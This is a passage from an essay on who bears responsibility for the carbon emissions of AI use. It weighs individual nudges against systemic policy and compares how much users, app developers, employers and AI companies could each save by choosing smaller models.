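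BP's motives don't make carbon footprints useless. Without them, nobody could tell that user A's choice of model hardly matters and user C's matters much more. The advertisements misled people mainly by leaving out the decisions that households don't control. A household can vacuum less, but it can't decide whether an oil company drills new wells or whether its town has a bus service.

The comparison with AI companies only partly works, because BP encouraged people to worry about their footprints, whereas Google and OpenAI's chief executive have published per-prompt figures that make using AI look harmless. Both approaches direct attention to the individual customer, and a tiny per-prompt figure can distract people from a company's total emissions as easily as guilt can, though Google does publish its total too.

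### Do individual remedies displace laws?

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent years designing ways to help individuals make better choices, and now think that focusing on individuals was a mistake. Their paper *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023) uses "i-frame" for policies that try to change individual behaviour within the existing system, and "s-frame" for those that change the system itself, such as taxes and regulations. An energy label for AI models would be an i-frame policy, and a tax on data centres' emissions an s-frame one.

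One of their complaints is that i-frame policies achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals.

Even a policy that changes many people's choices may not change the environmental outcome. In a Swiss trial, more than 85 percent of households stayed on a green electricity tariff when it was the default. Chater and Loewenstein reply that this mostly moves existing green power from some customers to others. At least when chips aren't in short supply, making a small AI model the default is better in this respect, because each answer takes less electricity.

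Their more serious worry is that i-frame policies reduce support for s-frame ones. In 2019 experiments by Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho, people who learned that a green-energy nudge was possible became less supportive of a carbon tax. In a Japanese study by Seth Werfel, households that had to report their own energy-saving actions also became less supportive of such a tax, especially if they reported many actions. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, suggests that the two approaches compete for limited attention, though they could in principle work together.

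Other evidence is weaker or contrary. Chater and Loewenstein cite one study with mixed results and a review of many studies that found environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for policies only slightly. A more recent experiment in Australia and Iran found that showing people individual climate solutions didn't reduce their support for systemic ones. The displacement effect probably occurs in some circumstances, but it seems too small and unreliable to justify silence about individual choices.

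None of these experiments tested AI use, but someone who switches to a small model might feel they have done their part and lose interest in how companies power data centres. In the 2019 experiments, support for a carbon tax rose when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. This suggests that a label showing user A that the switch saves 0.7 kg a year would be less likely to give false comfort than a green leaf beside the model's name.

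### The case for holding users responsible

Much of the criticism of AI use in universities is about institutions. Mitchell-Yellin (2024), in *AI is here to stay*, complains that universities which call climate change one of humanity's greatest challenges barely mention energy in their guidance on AI. The University Times (2026), a student newspaper at Trinity College Dublin, compares the college's June 2026 AI policy with its sustainability strategy in *Green GenAI?* and calls AI's environmental effects "often overlooked".

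Mitchell-Yellin rejects the excuse that AI is here to stay. People will probably always eat meat, but that doesn't settle whether they should, and the same is true of AI. Mitchell-Yellin doesn't want every university to ban it and accepts that some uses may be worth their emissions. Under this argument, people must think about their use of AI and be able to defend it. User A can meet that standard easily, and user C can meet it for difficult work but not for agents that run all night for no purpose.

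Other critics emphasise the example that users set. In *Teaching Climate Change in the Age of ChatGPT*, published by the American Association of University Professors, the English professor Debra Rosenthal asks how students can trust a teacher who uses AI in a course on climate change. She writes that using it to coach students through their papers feels "lazy but legitimate" in a general literature course, but negligent and reckless in a climate change course. The emissions are the same in both courses, so the difference must come from the message students receive.

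That concern is reasonable, but a teacher could also set a good example by showing students how to estimate an answer's energy use and when a small model is enough. One of Rosenthal's colleagues elsewhere suggests asking students to sign a pledge acknowledging the environmental harm of any AI they used. A student who asked 20 ordinary questions a day would cause about 0.2 kg of emissions in a 15-week term, roughly a tenth of the emissions from a hamburger. Students who signed a pledge that left out this number would learn to feel guilty about the wrong things.

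Users also create demand. A reader replying to Ritchie compares AI with fast fashion, where each purchase does little damage but companies take it as evidence that people want more. A subscriber who never opens the large model gives the company a slight reason to build fewer chips for it, and a customer who pays per token sends a clearer signal by spending less.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) offers a way to hold users responsible without blaming them. It builds on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Young distinguished liability for a particular past harm, which falls on whoever caused it, from the responsibility shared by everyone who takes part in an unjust system. In her example of sweatshops, factory owners, governments, shoppers and even the workers share a duty to change the system together, and how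 much each must do depends on their position and power.

Buddeberg counts data centres' water and energy use among the injustices linked to AI, and says citizens have responsibilities both as users and as members of the political public. The duty to fight injustice doesn't depend only on the chance of success, so "my vote won't matter" isn't a complete excuse. Ignorance, an employer's orders and competition don't remove the duty either. Young considered appeals to these common ways of avoiding responsibility under the liability model.

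Buddeberg's account fits the facts about AI better than blame does, but it gives little guidance about which model to pick. Buddeberg wants people to debate the rules for AI and expose injustice. User A could do more of that by asking a representative to support publishing AI's energy figures than by always choosing the small model. Everyone may also have so much to do under this account that nobody knows when they have done enough.

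### Who controls the choice

People choose models at very different scales. The table compares what each controls and the emissions a smaller model could avoid in a year if it did the work equally well. The developer's app makes a million short requests a day. The figures for the employer and the AI company come from the earlier estimates for defaults, and the AI company's figure is based on 80 percent of people keeping the small model.

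| Who chooses | What they control | What they can find out | CO2e avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | The model for their own questions, if their plan allows it | Tier and price | 0.7 kg |
| Developer of an app | The model for everyone who uses the app | Price, token counts and how well each model does the task | 34 tonnes |
| Employer of 1,000 heavy agent users | Approved models, defaults and suppliers | Total use, and whether the work gets worse | 180–540 tonnes |
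| AI company with a billion users like A | Defaults, routing, chips, sites and power supply | Metered energy use | 520,000 tonnes |

A duty can appear as the scale grows, as it does for the developer. Switching to a smaller model saves only 0.27 Wh per request, the same as for user A, but over a year the developer's switch avoids about $6,500 of climate damage at $190 a tonne. Testing a smaller model for a week costs $2,400 if the developer's time is worth $60 an hour, and switching would probably lower the company's bill too. A developer who never runs the test is neglecting a significant reason to do so, though user A can reasonably ignore the question.

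Employers have some power over suppliers as well. Roling describes a video-game producer who considered the carbon intensity of server farms when choosing a cloud company, and thinks large buyers of AI can do the same. If an employer approves only the largest model, its staff can do little except object, so they are much less to blame for using it.

AI companies have the most control and the best information. They sometimes cite competition as an excuse, and Gilbert says developers believe they can't spare the time to work on energy efficiency, although researchers have shown how to cut the electricity used in training by two-thirds. Competition may explain a company's choice without excusing it, especially if a cheap improvement would have kept the model just as good. A company that measures its energy use but keeps the figures secret has even less excuse, because it also keeps its customers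 ignorant.

Heavy use alone doesn't make someone blameworthy. A hospital's developer may choose a large model for millions of requests because the small one misses urgent messages, and that could be the right decision. An engineer who only carries out the decision is less responsible than the manager who made it, even though the emissions are the same.

A company can be at fault for a wasteful default while user C is also at fault for never changing it. Research that Chater and Loewenstein cite shows that people tend to blame users less when they blame companies more, but blaming one more doesn't require blaming the other less.

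C deserves no blame if an employer requires the large model. But once C knows which jobs the small model does reliably, C has no good excuse for sending them to the largest one out of habit. A colleague could then fairly tell C to stop wasting electricity, though harsher criticism would be out of proportion to a few hundred kilograms of emissions a year.
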